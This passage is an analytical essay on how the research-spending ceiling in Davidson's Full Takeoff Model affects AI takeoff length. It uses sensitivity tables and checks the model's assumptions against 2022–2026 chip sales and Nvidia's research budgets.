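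Duplication does not change the long-run forecast if the duplication parameter λ is below one but has always had the same value. Budget growth of 17% then produces slower growth in effective research, but past budgets also bought less effective research than their dollar growth suggests. The value of r estimated from the past is therefore higher by the same proportion, and the two changes cancel out. Duplication still lengthens the delay before chips start to improve at the new pace, as Davidson notes, and a takeoff of about three years is short enough for that delay to matter. Duplication would also reduce the long-run rate if a rushed boom involved more of it than the industry's normal growth did.

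### Growing from a large base

The growth of ASML and Nvidia up to 2021 is the most direct evidence on how chip companies respond to strong demand, but a whole industry can't grow the way a single company can, by hiring from its competitors. ASML and Nvidia expanded their research at 17% and 19% a year, while research spending across the semiconductor industry grew at about 4%. They may also be unrepresentative, because Davidson chose them for their fast-rising sales. TSMC is a counterexample, since its spending on factories grew much faster than its research.

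The American booms have the opposite problem, because they involved a whole country but mostly began with small budgets. Civilian federal research spending grew from $1.7 billion in 1950 to $34 billion in 1966, in 2000 prices. Prices rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2022, so the 1966 figure is around $55 billion in 2022 prices, less than the $80 billion from which chip research starts. Total American research spending, public and private, had a larger base and grew more slowly. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, it grew at 11% a year after inflation from 1953 to 1961, at 7% from 1961 to 1966 and at only 0.3% from 1966 to 1971.

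Chip research, however, is still only a small share of the economy. At $80 billion, it is 0.09% of world output, and civilian federal research was almost the same share of American output in 1950. That share rose to 1.0% within 15 years, so there is a precedent for a budget growing from roughly today's share to the 1% ceiling. The precedent is imperfect because the growth happened in a single rich country, covered many fields and came mostly from NASA. There is no similar precedent for one field reaching 3%.

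How long growth can last depends mostly on the size of the starting budget. Growth of 17% a year is a reasonable guess for spending in the first few years after the wake-up, though a jump could make it too low. Over 20 years, it looks too high. From 1950 to 1970, American defence research grew by an average of 9% a year and civilian research by 14%. Over 20 years, those rates multiply a budget by about 6 and 15, while 17% multiplies it by 30.

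## What happens to takeoff when the ceiling is moved

If spending on chip research grew 17% a year, it would take about 15 years to reach Davidson's 1% ceiling and about 20 to reach 3%, or longer if the ceilings rise with world output. The median takeoff in the simulation lasts about three years, so neither ceiling would limit spending in a typical run unless this growth had started more than a decade before takeoff.

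The spending boom starts before takeoff, but probably not long before. Spending accelerates at the wake-up, at 6% automation, while takeoff starts at 20%. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the model assumes that going from about 1% to 20% automation takes half as many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute as going from 20% to 100%. Davidson's best guess for the second step is four orders of magnitude, so the first takes two, and the wake-up comes partway through it. Open Philanthropy's summary gives an average pace of half an order of magnitude a year if AI does none of the research. At that pace, the wake-up comes less than four years before takeoff.

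The next table shows what the research budget would be at the end of takeoff, as a share of world output, if the wake-up came four years before takeoff and no ceiling applied. The simulated takeoff lengths come from a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 randomly drawn sets of inputs, according to Epoch AI. For his own estimates, Davidson adjusted the results by eye to account for sudden breakthroughs and for delays in training and deploying AI.

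| Percentile | Takeoff in the simulation | Research share at its end | Davidson's own estimate of takeoff | Research share at its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.16% | 0.3 years | 0.15% |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 0.22% | 3 years | 0.22% |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 0.42% | 10 years | 0.58% |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 0.83% | 20 years | 2.4% |

In the median case, a ceiling would limit research spending only if it were below about 0.2% of output. The 1% ceiling starts to matter around the slowest tenth of outcomes, and the 3% ceiling only in even slower ones, such as the 28-year takeoff at the simulation's 99th percentile. The table probably understates research spending in the slow cases, because a larger gap between 20% and 100% also means a longer wait between the wake-up and takeoff. Either way, moving the ceiling between 1% and 3% mostly changes how long the slowest takeoffs last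 and has almost no effect on the median.

### A simplified calculation with gradual growth

The calculation below uses Davidson's formula for chip progress, with r set to 5.2. It starts from a yearly budget of $70 billion and past research worth $1.17 trillion. The second figure is $70 billion divided by 6%, the rate at which Davidson says cumulative input is currently growing. The budget grows 17% a year until it reaches a fixed ceiling and stays there.

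| Ceiling | Share of $85 trillion | Years to reach it | Doublings after 7 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 billion (no growth) | 0.08% | 0 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| $170 billion | 0.2% | 5 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| $425 billion | 0.5% | 11 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 13.7 |
| $850 billion | 1% | 15 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 16.3 |
| $2.5 trillion | 3% | 21 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 18.1 |

A median takeoff ends roughly seven years after the wake-up. Even a ceiling of $170 billion makes little difference over that period, because spending reaches it only in the sixth year and cumulative spending barely changes. The loss is 0.2 doublings, a delay of about six weeks if effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. If research spending didn't grow at all after the wake-up, the loss would be 1.8 doublings, or about 13 months. That is close to the longest delay any ceiling could cause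 in the median case if spending otherwise grew at 17%.

Over ten years, the $170 billion ceiling removes 1.2 doublings, a little over a third of an order of magnitude. At the same pace, AGI would arrive about nine months later. The delay is closer to 11 months if the pace is calculated from growth rates at the end of the decade, when chips improve more slowly under the ceiling and developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips. The delay could also be as short as three or four months if AI automation makes the passage from 20% to 100% about two and a half times faster, as Davidson estimates.

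Most of this delay would lengthen takeoff instead of postponing its start. Spending reaches $170 billion about five years after the wake-up, by which time takeoff should already have begun. A lower ceiling could bind before AI reached the 20% mark, which would postpone the start too.

The ceilings in Davidson's two documents give the same result for nearly 15 years. By year 20, the lower of the two has reduced progress by 1.8 doublings, or a little over a year's worth. The $170 billion ceiling has reduced it by 8.4 doublings by then, which is about five years' worth at the same pace and more if the pace slows.

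The 20-year figures need the most caution because they hold r at 5.2 while FLOP per dollar rises up to 300,000-fold. The Full Takeoff Model instead lowers r by an equal amount for each tenfold improvement, so that r reaches zero at the physical limit. If that limit is 10^25 operations per dollar, seven orders of magnitude away, 20 years of growth without a binding ceiling yield 12.6 doublings instead of 18.1. The 1% ceiling reduces this to 11.7, and the $170 billion ceiling reduces it to 8.0. The gap between the 1% and 3% ceilings shrinks to about six months of progress. Davidson reports that limits of 10^25 or higher don't significantly affect his results, presumably because most runs reach AGI well before chips approach those limits.

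The ten-year total also depends on the starting total. Davidson gives the current growth of cumulative input as about 4% in one place and 6% in another, and the data behind his estimate of r show 5.4%. At 4%, past research would be worth $1.75 trillion, and the ten-year total would fall from 7.1 doublings to 5.4. That is a larger change than the $170 billion ceiling makes. Better data on past research spending would therefore improve the ten-year figure more than a better estimate of a distant ceiling would.

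The calculation also assumes that no work is duplicated, that chips are manufactured as soon as they are designed, and that laboratories can get equipment as fast as they can hire. It leaves out research done by AI systems. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the simulation has a separate production function for hardware research, and Davidson's best guess is that physical equipment performs 30% of the tasks in it. A shortage of equipment could therefore hold back research even when the money is available.

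### The growth rate matters more than the ceiling

Davidson's plausible range for annual growth runs from 8% to 35%. Over seven years, chips improve by 3.4 doublings at the bottom of that range and 7.8 at the top. The difference is 1.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute, far more than any plausible choice of ceiling produces over the same period with growth at 17%.

The ceiling also matters more when spending grows faster. At 35% a year, spending reaches 1% of today's output in about seven years and 3% in about ten. After ten years, FLOP per dollar has doubled 14.0 times under the 3% ceiling and 12.1 times under the 1% ceiling, a difference of a little over a year of progress. The growth rate and the ceiling are probably related too. Governments that came to see chip research as a race would probably raise budgets faster and tolerate a higher final level, while a shortage of specialists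 would make spending grow more slowly and stop growing sooner. Changing one input at a time therefore understates how different these outcomes could be.

### If spending jumps to the ceiling

The ceiling matters much more if spending can jump straight to it, a possibility that Davidson's model leaves out. The table shows how much chips improve in the three years after various jumps. The last column allows for duplicated work by setting λ, the parameter for how well research scales within a year, to two thirds, which is roughly Davidson's best guess. It also raises r from 5.2 to 7.8 to keep the formula consistent with past progress.

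| Research budget | Doublings in 3 years | Doublings with duplicated work |
|---|---|---|
| $70 billion, growing at 17% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Doubles at once, then grows at 17% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Jumps to $425 billion (0.5%) | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Jumps to $850 billion (1%) | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| Jumps to $2.5 trillion (3%) | 15.0 | 9.4 |

Fifteen doublings are about 4.5 orders of magnitude, more than the gap between 20% and 100% automation in Davidson's best guess. Better chips would then take AI through takeoff in under three years without larger training budgets or better algorithms. A ceiling of $425 billion would reduce their contribution to 1.7 orders of magnitude. Duplicated work narrows the difference between the two ceilings, but the remaining difference still equals more than three years of progress at half an order of magnitude a year.

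These are upper limits on what a jump could achieve, because no one could hire and equip so many researchers at once. *GATE*'s multiplier of 0.35 gives a rough idea of what happens if much of the money goes into higher pay. A jump to $2.5 trillion would then buy only about 3.5 times as much research as today's budget, and a jump to $425 billion about 1.9 times as much. With r at 5.2 and no duplicated work, three years of research would yield 3.7 doublings at the higher ceiling and 2.2 at the lower one. The sixfold difference between the ceilings would make a difference of about 11 months.

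Manufacturing delays reduce the effect further. The Full Takeoff Model adds each year's chip production to the world's existing stock, so new designs spread through the stock only gradually. Users can also add a lag between designing a chip and starting to make it. With a two-year lag, chips entering production three years after the jump would use only the first year's research. In the version without duplicated work or higher pay, that year's research produces 8.6 doublings after a jump to $2.5 trillion and 2.3 after a jump to $425 billion.

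A jump in spending at the wake-up would have more time to produce results, but some of that progress would come before takeoff and make it start earlier. The date of AGI could therefore change by more than the length of takeoff does.

A smaller jump is more plausible, but spending would then take longer to reach the ceiling. If the budget doubled to $140 billion and then grew at 17%, it would reach $850 billion after about 11 years and $2.5 trillion after 17. Each further doubling of the initial budget would bring these dates forward by about four years. The budget would have to jump almost fourfold to reach the 1% ceiling within seven years of the wake-up. That is well beyond Davidson's suggestion that spending could plausibly more than double in one quick step, though it is not impossible for a government that treated chip research as an emergency.

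### What else moves takeoff in the simulation

The full simulation includes effects that the simple calculation leaves out. Open Philanthropy's summary shows how Davidson arrives at his central estimate:

| Stage of the estimate | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Toy model with rising investment but no AI automation | 8 years |
| Full model, still without AI automation | about 12 years |
| AI automation added | about 5 years |
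| Median of many runs, before allowing for easier automation of AI research | about 4 years |
| Allowing for easier automation of hardware and software research | about 3 years |

The fall from five years to four comes from a smaller gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% automation. If AGI needs relatively little effective compute, it can't need 10,000 times as much as AI that reaches 20% automation, because developers had already trained models that would fall inside that gap. Random draws that meet this restriction have a median gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of 4.

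The amount of compute AGI requires also strongly affects takeoff for a second reason. If AGI is relatively easy to develop, AI reaches the 20% mark while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. A developer can then expand its training runs by taking more of the supply. Davidson imagines one buyer obtaining most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and making the largest training run 100 times bigger. That would cover two of the four orders of magnitude without any improvement in FLOP per dollar. He expects the fraction of chips in the largest run to grow at about 75% a year after the wake-up, much faster than chips improve early in a research boom. The fastest takeoffs are therefore the least sensitive to a limit on research spending.

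The *Takeoff speeds report* also compares scenarios with and without AI automation. The names "short", "medium" and "long" are Davidson's.

| Scenario | Takeoff with AI automation | Takeoff without it |
|---|---|---|
| Short, best guess | 3.7 years | 16.5 years |
| Medium, best guess | 5.0 years | 14.0 years |
| Long, best guess | 15.7 years | 63.6 years |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |
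| Medium, conservative | 27.0 years | 46.5 years |

The 14-year figure for the medium scenario differs slightly from the 12 years in the summary, but the general conclusion is the same. Changing a few uncertain inputs together changes the length of takeoff from less than six months to 27 years, while lowering the ceiling from 3% to 1% has no effect during the first decade and a half of gradual growth. The ceiling matters more in the scenarios without AI automation because spending has time to reach it. With a four-year lead, the budget would be about 1% of output at the end of a 14-year takeoff. In a 63-year takeoff, spending would reach either ceiling decades before the end.

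AGI timelines and takeoff speed also depend on the returns to software research. Davidson assumes that each doubling of cumulative software research doubles the efficiency of algorithms 1.25 times. He says that using 2.5, the value he first derived from progress in image recognition, would bring AGI forward by about three years and make takeoff faster. By comparison, in the median case, stopping all growth in chip research spending after the wake-up would delay AGI by about one year.

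A search found no published runs that change only the ceiling on hardware research, and no ranking of the ceiling or the 17% growth rate against the model's other inputs. Epoch AI published an analysis of which parameters matter most, but describes it as "superficial". The simplified calculations above therefore estimate what the full model would show. They could be wrong if feedback from AI automation magnifies small differences in chip quality, since better chips allow larger training runs, which let AI do more of the research. Anyone can test this by running the public version of the model twice, changing only the ceiling.

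A limit on buying chips is likely to matter sooner than a limit on research, because buying more chips adds to the compute available for training without the wait for new designs. Cotra's Bio Anchors report capped the cost of the largest training run at 0.25% of world output. Davidson's limit is much higher, which is one of three reasons he gives for predicting AGI in 2043 instead of 2053. The others are AI automation and the possibility of using huge amounts of compute to run slightly less capable AI.

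### Criticism of the investment assumptions

In the Full Takeoff Model, spending grows at preset rates up to a preset ceiling. Investors don't choose how much to spend by comparing costs with expected profits. This is a serious weakness for working out where spending stops, because that decision should depend on how much each research dollar saves chip buyers.

Davidson's defence is that supply will limit investment more than willingness to pay will. He notes that no one could have spent $100 billion on AI chips in 2022, because Nvidia's data-centre revenue was only about $10 billion. Anyone who tried would have had to settle for chips poorly suited to AI. Anyone trying to spend that much on software researchers would have run out of good candidates.

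This is a good argument for limiting how fast research can grow, but it doesn't establish a final level. Suppliers can build factories and universities can train engineers if demand lasts for 20 years. The argument also counts against a large sudden jump, which is when the ceiling has the most effect.

Another problem is how the model dates the wake-up. It derives the compute needed for every level of automation from the requirement for AGI and the gap between 20% and 100% automation. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, while the requirement for 20% automation stays the same. The gap grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, and the distance from 1% to 20% grows in proportion, from two to 3.5. Because the 20% mark is fixed, the 1% mark now needs about 30 times less compute, and the 6% mark also becomes easier to reach.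 The wake-up therefore comes earlier when the last tasks become harder, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

An earlier wake-up and a longer takeoff both give research spending more time to grow, which makes it more likely to reach the 1% ceiling. Part of the ceiling's apparent importance in slow takeoffs may therefore come from the assumption about early tasks.

Davidson replies that the exact shape of the curve matters less than the size of the gap. He would have guessed that going from 1% to 20% takes at least as much additional compute as going from 20% to 100%. He chose a shorter early stretch because the longer one would have forced him either to rule out large gaps or to conclude that the systems of 2022 could already do much more than 1% of cognitive tasks. Even 1% would have been worth about $500 billion a year, while estimates of AI revenue at the time ranged from $10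 billion to $100 billion. These constraints explain why he needed a compromise, but they don't make the wake-up date more reliable, so anyone testing a ceiling should also vary that date independently.

A ceiling defined as a share of output also depends on how AI affects economic growth. In a simplified version of the model without bottlenecks, AI adds half a percentage point to growth for every 1% of tasks it automates, if effective compute grows at 100% a year. Once AI has automated about 28% of tasks, output grows at 17%, as fast as the research budget. If the budget's growth stayed at 17% after that, spending would fall further below the ceiling each year. But Davidson assumes that faster economic growth raises growth in every sector by the same amount, in which case research spending would keep approaching the ceiling as quickly as before. Bottlenecks would raise the 28% threshold.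 An economic boom caused by AI doesn't make the ceiling bind sooner under either assumption about the budget.

Finally, the model may understate how much research contributed to past growth in computing power. It attributes all growth in chip spending to buying more chips, although Davidson suspects that prices per chip also rose because the chips were better. Correcting this would raise the estimated returns to research, so any binding ceiling would slow hardware progress more. It would also lower his forecast for how quickly factories can increase production. He guesses that the first effect is larger and that the net change is fairly small.

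## The chip boom since 2022 as a test of the revenue ratio

World chip sales have more than tripled since Davidson collected his figures, which makes it possible to check his assumption that research spending keeps pace with revenue. He started from about $550 billion of sales and $70 billion of research, a ratio of 13%. In December 2026, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which compiles the industry's sales data, forecast sales of $1.8 trillion for that year and $2.6 trillion for 2027, according to Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs* (2026). The 2026 figure is fairly secure because WSTS already had three quarters of results. Industry data reported in Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026) put third-quarter sales alone at $517.7 billion, almost as much as Davidson's starting figure for a full year.

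### The ratio for the whole industry

Research spending is harder to measure than sales, and the best recent figure covers only American companies, which earn about half of the world's chip revenue. They spent $56.2 billion on research in 2024, or 17.7% of their sales, according to *Decoupling Risks*, a paper by ITIF, an American think tank that wants fewer export controls on chips. The average for 2015 to 2024 was 18.3%, so a constant ratio described these companies fairly well before the boom.

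Companies outside the United States probably spend a smaller share. TSMC spent 7.1% of its revenue on research and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix 6.9%, apparently in 2024. These figures come from a list in the industry forum discussion *SemiConductor R&D Spend by Company*, where users attribute it to the research firm TechInsights. If all non-American companies spent 7%, world research spending in 2024 was about $78 billion, or 12% of world sales. If they spent the same share as American companies, it was about $112 billion, or 18%. Davidson's 13% was therefore still plausible in 2024.

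The next table extends both estimates past 2024 under three assumptions about how fast research grew after that year. Each range runs from the lower estimate to the higher one.

| Year | World chip sales | Ratio if research grew 5% a year | Ratio if it grew 17% | Ratio if it grew as fast as Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $631 billion | 12–18% | 12–18% | 12–18% |
| 2025 | $796 billion | 10–15% | 12–17% | 14–20% |
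| 2026 (forecast) | $1,803 billion | 5–7% | 6–9% | 10–14% |

The ratio may not have fallen much in 2025, but it almost certainly fell in 2026. To keep it at 13%, the industry would have had to spend about $230 billion on research that year, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Even if every chip company had increased its research spending as fast as Nvidia did, the ratio would be a fifth lower than in 2024. Inflation of 3% a year would add at most about half a percentage point to the 2026 figures in the 5% and 17% columns.

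The average also combines companies with very different ratios. On the same list, Broadcom spent 30.3% of its revenue on research and Intel 33.6%. Intel had $53 billion of revenue in 2024, so it accounted for roughly 30% of all research by American chip companies. One forum user points out that Intel has to pay for both product design and manufacturing research, while most of its rivals pay for only one. Its ratio is also high because its sales are weak relative to what it is trying to develop. The industry's ratio therefore depends a good deal on which companies earn the revenue, and companies with low ratios have recently grown faster.

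### Nvidia's research budget

Nvidia is the clearest example of what happens to research spending when sales soar. The mid-2026 results in the table are from NVIDIA (2026), and the older figures are from Equibles' copy of the company's quarterly filing.

| Six months to late July | Revenue | Research | Research share | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $56.1 billion | $5.8 billion | 10.4% | 77% |
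| 2025 | $90.8 billion | $8.3 billion | 9.1% | 67% |
| 2026 | $177.8 billion | $13.4 billion | 7.5% | 75% |

Nvidia's research spending more than doubled in two years, but its revenue more than tripled. In the last quarter of this period, it spent $7.1 billion on research, or 7.3% of its $96.2 billion revenue. The share has probably fallen further since. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported $115.8 billion of revenue and $9.2 billion of operating expenses, which also include sales and administration. If research made up 84% of those expenses, as it did in the previous quarter, it was about $7.7 billion, or 6.7% of revenue.

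Over the two years in the table, Nvidia's revenue grew at a continuous rate of 58% a year and its research spending at 42%. Research spending therefore grew about 72% as fast as revenue, and the ratio is similar for each year separately. Davidson's growth rates after the wake-up, 17% for research and 22% for chip spending, give 77%. Nvidia's figures therefore fit his growth rates much better than they fit the constant ratio he used to derive the ceiling. One company over two years is a small sample, but Nvidia is the company that has gained most from the boom.

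Nvidia had the money to spend more on research. In the quarter to July 2026 it returned about $26 billion to shareholders, almost four times what it spent on research. Its managers may have doubted that further projects would pay, or been unable to find enough good engineers. The fixed cost of a chip design probably explains much of why Nvidia did not spend more.

Higher pay seems to explain only part of the budget increase. In Nvidia's financial tables, company-wide share-based pay rose 28% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while research spending rose 62%. Some of the extra money goes to computing power. Nvidia had $26.0 billion of multi-year cloud agreements in late 2025, up from $12.6 billion a quarter earlier, to support its research and its own cloud service, according to the finance chief's commentary published by Boardroom Alpha. Computers are much easier to add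 than experienced chip designers, so research spending on computing can grow faster than the workforce.

### Prices, profit margins and volume

A falling ratio means less if revenue rose mainly because chips became more expensive. A company that sells the same memory chip for three times the price has more money for R&D but no new product to develop.

Much of the 2026 boom is of this kind. WSTS expects memory sales to rise from $230 billion in 2025 to $1,023 billion in 2026, accounting for 79% of the whole market's growth, and attributes the increase partly to higher average prices. It expects sales of everything else to rise by about 38%, from $566 billion to $780 billion. In August, the research firm Gartner also described an unusually strong cycle in memory prices and forecast that revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, would more than triple in a year, according to IANS's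 *Global semiconductor revenue likely to touch $1.9 trillion in 2027* (2026).

The area of silicon shipped is a rough measure of chip volume. Shipments of silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers make chips, rose only 13.4% by area in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to SEMI (2026), the industry's equipment and materials association. Chip sales rose 146.8% over the same period, based on the September averages in EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026). Sales per square inch of wafer therefore rose from about $63 to $138. Some of that reflects a shift to more advanced chips, which pack more computing power or memory into the same area, and wafers also take months to become finished chips. But a rise this large in one year must come mostly from higher prices.

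The shift towards memory would have lowered the industry's ratio even if no company had changed its own. Suppose memory makers always spend 7% of revenue on research and all other chip companies 15%. With memory at 29% of sales, as in 2025, the combined ratio is 12.7%, the same as Davidson's corrected figure. With memory at 57%, as WSTS expects for 2026, it drops to 10.5%.

Nvidia's case is different, because there is no sign that its research share fell simply because it charged customers a bigger markup. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for production, was about the same in 2026 as in 2024, although a $4.5 billion charge related to its H20 chips temporarily lowered it in 2025. Production costs grew 3.4-fold over the two years, slightly more than revenue. Higher memory prices contributed to that growth, so production costs are only an approximate guide to volume.

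These price rises also conflict with Davidson's assumption in the Full Takeoff Model that all growth in chip spending buys more chips. In 2026, a large part of that growth went to higher prices for the same memory. Entering the year's sales growth into the model as growth in chip quantity would greatly overstate the increase in the world's computing power.

### Research that the ratio leaves out

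Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI design their own AI chips, often with help from companies such as Broadcom. The five companies include their share of the design spending in their general research budgets, which don't list chip design separately. Users of the SemiWiki forum suspect that the TechInsights list leaves out such companies, along with Chinese chip makers. Omitting them would affect both the research spending and the revenue in the ratio, though a company that uses its own chips may not record any revenue from them.

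Suppliers of equipment and materials also do research that improves chips. Equipment makers billed $48.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from a year earlier (SEMI, 2026), or about $195 billion at an annual rate. If they spent 13% of that amount on research, they would add about $25 billion a year to research spending.

Start-ups fund much of their research with investors' money before they have sales. When a larger company acquires the results, it may not record the payment as research. Nvidia's accounts for the first half of its 2027 financial year list a $2.9 billion outflow under the name of Groq, a chip start-up, among its financing costs. Nvidia now sells an AI processor called Groq 3. The United States, the European Union and China also subsidise their chip industries, but much of that money pays for factories.

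Accounting rules blur the boundary further. If a laboratory buys a computer or a machine for research, the purchase counts as capital spending, and its cost is added to research expense only gradually as the equipment loses value. Nvidia spent $4.4 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets in the first half of its 2027 financial year, equal to a third of its research expense, though not all of this was for research. Forum users who say they have worked in the industry add that companies have some choice over whether to record early production as research or manufacturing, and that some label manufacturing costs as research to claim tax credits. These accounts are anonymous, but they are a reason not to read much into a difference of one or two percentage points between companies.

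The missing research probably didn't keep the true ratio at 13%. If ordinary chip companies increased research by 17% a year, they spent between $110 billion and $157 billion in 2026, $73 billion to $120 billion less than the $230 billion required. Equipment makers might account for $25 billion of the shortfall. In-house design teams, start-ups and governments would have to account for the rest, about two to three times what Nvidia spends on all its research. Davidson's starting ratio also left out the part of this spending that existed before the boom, so their spending would have to be even larger for the ratio not to have fallen.

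### Whether the wake-up has begun

Davidson expects spending on chip research to grow about 5% a year before the wake-up and 17% a year afterwards, both adjusted for inflation. Nvidia's research spending has grown far faster than either rate. He put it at about $4 billion in 2021, and in the latest reported quarter it was equivalent to $28 billion a year, seven times as much.

Nvidia's growth is a poor guide to the whole industry's, but the company is large enough to affect the total. Its annualized research spending rose by about $15 billion between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. If every other company had kept its budget constant, this would have raised world spending on chip research by 6% to 9% a year, or 3% to 6% after inflation of about 3%. For growth to reach 17% a year after inflation, the other companies would have needed to increase their combined budgets by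 35% to 40% in two years. That is possible in such a strong market, but the rise in sales doesn't establish it. Before most of the boom, ITIF projected that American companies' research spending would grow from $56 billion to $72 billion in five years, or about 5% a year. The same paper cites a forecast that world chip sales would pass $1 trillion by 2030, which appears to have happened four years early.

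The evidence on chip purchases is much stronger. Davidson expects chip spending to grow 22% a year after the wake-up. As a continuous rate, world sales grew only about 4% or 5% a year between his starting point and 2024, then 23% in 2025. WSTS's forecast for 2026 implies 82%, or 32% without memory chips. Growth therefore sped up in about 2025 across the industry, although sales of AI chips took off earlier.

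Large technology companies account for much of this. Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of products to the biggest cloud and internet companies in the quarter to October 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). At that rate, they would spend $240 billion a year with Nvidia, on top of their capital spending on buildings, power and other suppliers' chips. Davidson noted that no one could have spent $100 billion on AI chips in 2022, but four years later Nvidia's data-centre business earned $107.6 billion in a single quarter.

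Nvidia has also committed to $390 billion of future supplies, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and attributes the increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Gartner expected AI data centres to account for 36.5% of chip revenue in 2026, or about $570 billion. Spending on these chips alone would equal around 0.7% of world output of $85 trillion.

In the model, the wake-up happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth perhaps $3 trillion a year if the value is proportional to Davidson's $10 trillion for 20%. Investors have clearly woken up to AI in the ordinary sense, but their spending can't show whether AI has reached that level. They may be paying for abilities they expect later, and some forecasters think the boom will end before those abilities arrive. It makes sense to date the wake-up to 2025 or slightly earlier when forecasting chip spending, but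 the date is less certain for research spending.

If research spending has grown at 17% a year since 2024 and continues to, it will reach $850 billion, the 1% ceiling in the released model, between 2036 and 2038, and $2.5 trillion, the older 3% ceiling, between 2042 and 2044. The boom has therefore not brought research spending close to either ceiling, even though chip sales are already almost a fifth of Davidson's $10 trillion cap on spending on computation.

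### The ceiling at today's ratio

The next table derives the ceiling as Davidson did, but with newer ratios and without his final halving. The 2026 estimates assume that research spending grew 17% a year from 2024.

| Ratio used | Research as a share of chip sales | Ceiling if chip spending reaches $10 trillion | Ceiling if it reaches $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's figures, corrected | 12.7% | 1.5% of world output | 4.5% |
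| American companies, 2024 | 17.7% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| World industry, 2026 | 6–9% | 0.7–1.0% | 2.1–3.1% |
| World industry, 2026, with memory sales at their 2025 level | 11–16% | 1.3–1.8% | 3.8–5.5% |
| Nvidia, quarter to July 2026 | 7.3% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

At the current ratio and the lower limit on chip spending, research spending would stop rising at 0.7% to 1.0% of world output, close to the ceiling in the released model. The match is partly luck, because it depends on one year's memory prices and a long-run limit shouldn't. If memory prices returned to their 2025 level, the ratio would recover and the implied ceiling would almost double.

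A constant ratio is also the wrong assumption if research spending continues to lag behind sales. Suppose chip sales rise from $1.8 trillion to $10 trillion and research spending grows 72% as fast, as Nvidia's did. Research spending would then rise about 3.5-fold, to between $380 billion and $540 billion, or 0.4% to 0.6% of world output. This estimate is better than the table's for predicting what chip companies would choose to spend during a fast boom. It is less useful for predicting where spending would eventually settle, because research could catch up if sales later stopped growing.

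The industry could afford to spend more on research than these figures show. Nvidia's operating profit was $63.7 billion in the quarter to July 2026, enough to pay for ten times its current research if it kept nothing for shareholders. The return on research, at least to chip buyers, has also risen, even as the share of revenue spent on it has fallen. By the formula used earlier for Davidson's model, one more dollar of research saved buyers about $1.80 a year when the world spent $550 billion on chips. With sales of $1.8 trillion and about $2 trillion of past research, it saves them more than $4.50 a year, or about $2.60 leaving out the rise in memory sales. The last two figures assume that r is still 5.2.

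## A plateau in AI spending as an early limit

Spending on chip research could also stop growing long before it reached 1% of world output. If AI earned much less than investors expect, or if AI companies could no longer raise money to build ever larger data centres, chip sales would level off, and research budgets probably would too. A plateau at $130 billion a year, near the middle of the range estimated above for 2026, would equal about 0.15% of the $85 trillion that Davidson uses for world output, and a smaller share of today's larger output. A limit that low would restrict spending even in a takeoff of median length.

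Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, works through this scenario using the data centres that train the largest models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and a site in Abilene was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of the much faster Blackwell chips in 2026. That is a 160-fold increase in raw computing power in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Improvements in chip performance per dollar account for only about 1.4-fold a year, and most of the rest comes from higher spending. The largest system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and, by Nesov's estimate, $22–28 billion in 2026. At the same pace it would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he finds borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks no one would pay unless AI had become much more capable by then.

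Once spending stops growing, the largest training system can grow only as fast as chips improve. Nesov calculates that repeating the 2,000-fold increase he expects between 2022 and 2028 would then take 22 years, until about 2050. In the comments he moves the date to 2045, because the largest AI companies would slowly get richer. He compares this to the dot-com bubble, whose largest projects cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. 25 years later, the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year. He expects a slump in the early 2030s and then a recovery, not smooth growth.

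Nesov doesn't particularly expect this to happen, since it requires that training models to reason stops producing worthwhile gains at larger scale and that nothing else transforms AI before 2045. The commercial condition is easier to check. A reply in the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that AI that is mildly useful to everyone would earn a winning company around $100 billion a year, as today's technology giants do, while AI that replaces workers could draw on a job market worth tens of trillions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate its own development, put a frontier AI company's revenue at about $20 billion in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, revenue would reach $100 billion in early 2027, so a plateau at that level would have to appear soon.

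### Would chips keep improving?

Nesov assumed that chips would keep improving 1.4-fold a year after AI spending stopped growing. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, questioned this in the comments. He expected steady improvement to require exponential growth in research spending and researcher hours. He thought that if total spending on chips levelled off, research at Nvidia and similar companies would too, and hardware gains would then "drop to near zero".

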